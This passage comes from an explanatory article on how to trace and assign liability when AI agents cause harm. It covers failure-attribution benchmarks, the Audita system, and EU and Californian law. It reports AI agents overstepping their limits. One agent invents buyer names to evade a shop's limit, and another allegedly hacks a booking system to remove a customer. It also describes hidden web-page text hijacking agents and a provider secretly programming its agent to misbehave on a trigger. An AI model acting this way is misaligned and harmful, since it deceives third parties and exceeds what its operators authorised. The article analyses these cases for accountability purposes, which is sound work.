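
It is safest for the vendor to keep names to itself until the evidence is strong. If a first test returns 300 sessions, the vendor could give the police only that number and wait for a second test. Its staff should open sessions only once few candidates remain, and should read only the part from the relevant time. Otherwise, a search for one fraudster could expose hundreds of private conversations to the vendor's employees.

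A vendor's response should depend on how certain the match is. A vendor might hold an agent's payments for ten minutes on a weak match, since most customers would hardly notice. Closing an account or disclosing the customer's name can do lasting damage, so these steps should require both human review of the match and other evidence, such as a payment record or the victim's server log. Even a short pause could be dangerous if the agent controls a medical device or a factory, so the vendor should call the customer first.

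Chocron and colleagues want vendors to keep requests secret from the operator, because a warning would give a fraudster time to switch accounts. But a person who never hears about a false match can't challenge it. The vendor could notify the operator when the investigation ends, or after a fixed period such as 90 days unless a judge extends it. The vendor should tell the operator what it searched for, who asked and what it disclosed, and explain how to appeal and how to claim compensation for a wrongful suspension.

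The vendor should delete the results for everyone it has ruled out, apart from a record of the search itself. If it kept the matches, a customer who matched three unrelated searches might start to look suspicious, though some customers will match that many by chance. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, a customer whose conversations fall within 100 searches will falsely match one or two of them on average. Vendors could also publish how many searches they ran, how many sessions matched and how many of those matches were wrong, so that outsiders can tell whether the false-match rates from the experiments hold for real customers.

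## Deciding who answers for the harm

Suppose the glass supplier has traced the 3,000 orders to the second agent, which was working on a task from the shop owner's purchasing agent. Before anyone pays, an investigator still has to find out which agent went wrong and at which step, and a court or the parties themselves have to decide which person or company must answer for the harm.

### Finding the faulty agent and step

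Researchers have tested whether software can find the mistake in a log. Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025, contains 184 logs from teams of agents that failed at a task. Experts marked the *decisive error* in each, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Du and Chen report that the best of the original methods, which had a language model judge the log, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

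The best results of 2026 are much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backward and forward. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. The method correctly traced the error to the second agent. Across the benchmark, it found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model only read each log to identify the agent and step at fault, it found the agent in 62.5% of cases but the step in only 17.9%, so most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method.

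Scores are much higher on benchmarks where researchers insert the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then adding a mistake. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) check whether each agent correctly used the information it received. They found the exact step where the error occurred in 57% to 81% of runs with inserted errors, but in only 31% and 54% of runs in the two parts of Who&When, where the errors arose naturally.

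Inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones for reasons unrelated to understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of one agent system from *Who&When Pro*. A simple classifier that read the wording of each step separately found every error, while GPT-4.1, which saw the whole run, found 58.8%. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, where the original logs had none. A company choosing a tool to locate agent errors should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures.

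On those, even the best method misses the exact step almost half the time and names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. That is too inaccurate for deciding who pays, but it can still help decide which part of a log to read first, particularly as Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs.

Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because many failures have no single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models look worse at attributing failures than they are because benchmarks accept only one answer. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent responsible for checking or coordinating the others stayed silent during the decisive error, yet the benchmark's answer was a different agent. In the jar case, the second agent ordered too much, but its provider's software also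 let it exceed the budget. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss.

### How Audita grades responsibility

Du and Chen designed their system, Audita, for such cases. All agents and human supervisors sign their messages. Each message lists the earlier messages it acts on and states its intended effect. The system seals the record at regular intervals so that later changes can be detected.

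After an incident, somebody defines the harm precisely, for example as "the agent ordered more than 200 jars". Audita then works in three stages:

1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order that the web shop refused.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages that would have had to be different for the harm not to happen. A missing message, such as a stop command that nobody sent, can also be a cause.
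3. It runs the incident again without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

The degree of responsibility for a cause is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages that have to change and |W| is the number that the test has to hold fixed at what they actually were. Suppose that two agents had each ordered 3,000 jars without knowing of the other. Changing one order would still leave too many jars, so both have to change, and each agent gets a degree of 1/2. In the actual case, either a correct order or a working budget check would have been enough. Both the second agent and the budget check therefore get a degree of 1.

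These degrees need not add up to one, so they can't serve as each party's share of the loss. If a court multiplied a $6,000 loss by each degree in the actual case, it would award the supplier $12,000. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for a court, which would still have to decide how much each party pays.

Audita finds a party that caused harm culpable only if the party also broke a duty that somebody registered for it, such as "pass on the budget unchanged". Du and Chen prove that a party whose own signed messages complied with its duties is never found culpable, even if the others conspire against it. For example, the second provider might secretly program its agent to misbehave whenever Purchaser Ltd's agent sends it a task. Purchaser Ltd's message would then be a cause of the harm, but Audita would clear the agent that sent it because the message correctly asked for 200 jars for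 at most $2,000. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, Audita always identified the innocent party as a cause and never found it culpable.

The guarantee holds only if nobody has stolen a signing key and each duty can be checked from a party's own messages and the inputs it acted on. Clearing everyone who had no part in the harm also requires that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. Hidden text on a web page would break that condition, so Audita could miss the page's author. Exact reruns require a model that gives the same output every time. Most agents use hosted models, for which a rerun gives only a probability.

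Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems. The total gap between the reported and true degrees of responsibility was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Audita made no errors in simulated factory incidents modelled on 42 robot accident reports. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language models named a culprit every time, although they could have answered "none".

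The correct answers rest on the same theory of responsibility as the system, which partly explains these scores. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, no better than ordinary language model judges. Its verdicts also depend heavily on the registered duties, so whoever writes those duties has great influence over who gets the blame. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

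### Operator, provider, vendor or toolmaker

Three areas of law mostly determine which people and companies are responsible for harm. *Negligence* covers harm that people cause by taking too little care. *Product liability* makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, usually without proof of carelessness. *Agency law* binds people to what others do with their authority.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so agency law applies to it only by analogy. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. It cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost.

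The table applies these general principles to three possible causes of the jar orders. Laws differ between countries, so the table shows where a claim would probably be strongest and does not predict a verdict. The price comparison site is the tool that an attacker might have hijacked.

| Cause | Shop owner | Agent providers | Model vendor | Owner of the comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless instruction: she wrote "buy every jar you can find" and set no budget | Strongest claim, since she authorised the purchase and took little care | Some fault if the product let her start without a spending limit | Very little | None |
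| Model error: the model turned 200 jars into 3,000 | Little fault beyond the 200 jars she wanted | Strongest claim against the second provider, whose software did not enforce the budget | Some fault if it knew of the problem and gave no warning | None |
| Malicious web page: hidden text told the agent to order 3,000 | Little fault | Second provider at fault if it lacked the usual protections against such text | Some fault if it had promised that its model would resist such text | Strongest claim if the owner planted the text; if a hacker did, only if the site's security was careless |

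The invented buyer names matter in every row. The shop owner did not ask her agent to deceive anyone, and a purchasing agent that uses false names to get around a shop's limit looks defective. The names also weaken a claim under agency law, because the supplier did not know it was dealing with the shop owner's agent and can hardly argue that it relied on the agent's apparent authority to buy 3,000 jars.

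A negligence claim has a different weakness. The supplier lost money, but nobody was injured and no property was damaged, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. The supplier might therefore recover only part of its costs, or nothing, even with perfect logs.

Court rulings in 2026 have only touched on these questions. In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. But Google had published the summaries itself, while the second agent was carrying out a task for a customer. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant concerned who had accessed Amazon's store and did not decide who pays for harm.

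An Australian incident is closer to the jar case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man asked his agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The man apparently had not asked it to break in. The proposed US AI AGENT Act also leaves open questions like whether he or a company should compensate the other customer.

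### Liability for withholding evidence

The companies that victims sue usually hold the logs, and European law will soon make withholding them riskier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Around September, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 countries as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more as having draft laws.

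The glass supplier could not use the Directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Suppose instead that an agent deletes a family's photos. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the agent provider to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The provider can try to disprove this, but its refusal to show the log may make a judge doubt its case.

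The family normally still has to prove that the defect caused the damage, but the court presumes this too if the damage is typical of the defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the family may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

Several other rules in the Directive also make tracing and record-keeping more important:

- A distributor that cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request is itself liable.
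- The victim has three years to sue, starting only when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims generally expire after ten years.
- A third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defect and a hacker together cause €10,000 of damage, the family can claim all of it from the provider, even if nobody ever finds the hacker.

The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a provider that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. The easier standard of proof may help the victim in that case, but a careless provider could still be better off without records. A disclosure duty therefore works best alongside a duty to keep logs.

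California no longer lets anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has applied since January 1, 2026. In the jar case, the second provider could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that its agent had acted on its own.

But AB 316 does not make the provider liable. The supplier still has to prove a claim, such as negligence, and the provider can argue that it did not cause the loss or could not have foreseen it. The provider can also point to the fault of others, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It could therefore blame the web page or the shop owner, and the logs would help the court decide whether the provider was right.

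### The person who clicked "approve"

A company that cannot blame its AI has more reason to blame a person. Suppose the second provider's app had sent the shop owner a request at 2:20 in the morning to "continue with the updated plan", and she had tapped "approve" on her phone. The log would contain her customer number, the time and the word "approved". It might look like proof that she wanted 3,000 jars, although the app never showed her the quantity.

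Critics of automation have long warned that people can take the blame for systems they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Action logs can make the problem worse, since the company that designs the approval screen usually also decides what the log records. The log will show an employee's name next to every step she approved, including those she had no time to read.

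Better records can reduce this risk. The log should include what the screen showed, how long the person had to decide, how many approvals she had handled that day and whether she could realistically refuse. If she approved an order for 3,000 jars within two seconds, and it was the fortieth request she had received in ten minutes, her approval is better evidence of how the product was designed than of what she wanted.

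A more basic remedy is to assign responsibilities to roles before anything goes wrong. The operator could answer for her instructions and her budget, the agent provider for enforcing the budget and designing clear approval screens, and the model vendor for warning of known faults. An approval would then shift responsibility only for what the screen clearly showed. Audita's registered duties work similarly, and would also hold a checker responsible for staying silent, which is easy to miss in a log of clicks.

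But if the provider writes the list of roles into its terms of use, it can assign nearly all responsibility to the customer. In advice reported by PYMNTS, a business news site, a law firm notes that contracts between companies do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look at who actually designed or controlled the agent. The EU Directive prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. For other losses, a regulator or an industry body that includes customers should draw up the roles.

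Roles can also leave gaps when agents from several companies interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some failures are beyond any single organisation's control. A default rule could close these gaps for victims. For example, a company that delegates a task to an outside agent could have to answer for the result unless it shows that somebody else was at fault.

### Strict liability

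Under *strict liability*, someone has to pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Axios describes the choice between this and liability for carelessness as a core dispute over AI agents. If operators were strictly liable, the supplier could get its money without anyone having to find the faulty step first.

Strict liability reduces the need to trace causes, but the supplier would still have to find the shop owner. In the earlier example of a careless operator, $500 of precautions cut the chance of a $50,000 incident from 5% to 1%, and weak tracing left her with a 12% chance of having to pay if an incident happened. Suppose strict liability raises the chance that a traced operator has to pay from 50% to 90%. Her chance of paying for an incident rises to 21.6%, and the precautions save her $432 on average, less than the $500 they cost. With better tracing to accounts, her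 chance of paying is 64.8% and the precautions save her $1,296 on average, more than they cost.

It can also be unfair. The shop owner might have set a sensible budget and chosen a reputable product, and still have to pay because of text a criminal hid on a web page. A large loss could bankrupt her and leave the supplier with nothing. Making the agent provider strictly liable would spread the cost across its customers. If a product with a million customers caused 200 incidents a year at $6,000 each, the provider could cover them by charging each customer $1.20 a year. But a start-up with 500 customers might not survive a single large claim without insurance, and an operator who runs an open-weight model with her own software may have no provider to sue.

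If the provider always paid, operators would also have less reason to set budgets or give careful instructions. The law could reduce this problem by letting the provider recover what it paid the victim from a careless operator, a model vendor or the owner of a hijacked site. The EU Directive gives companies such a right against one another when more than one is liable, although the victim must still prove a defect. With strict liability and a right of recovery, the glass supplier would not have to wait while the companies argued about their logs. Purchaser Ltd and the second provider would have good reason to keep accurate logs, because each would need them to recover what it had paid.
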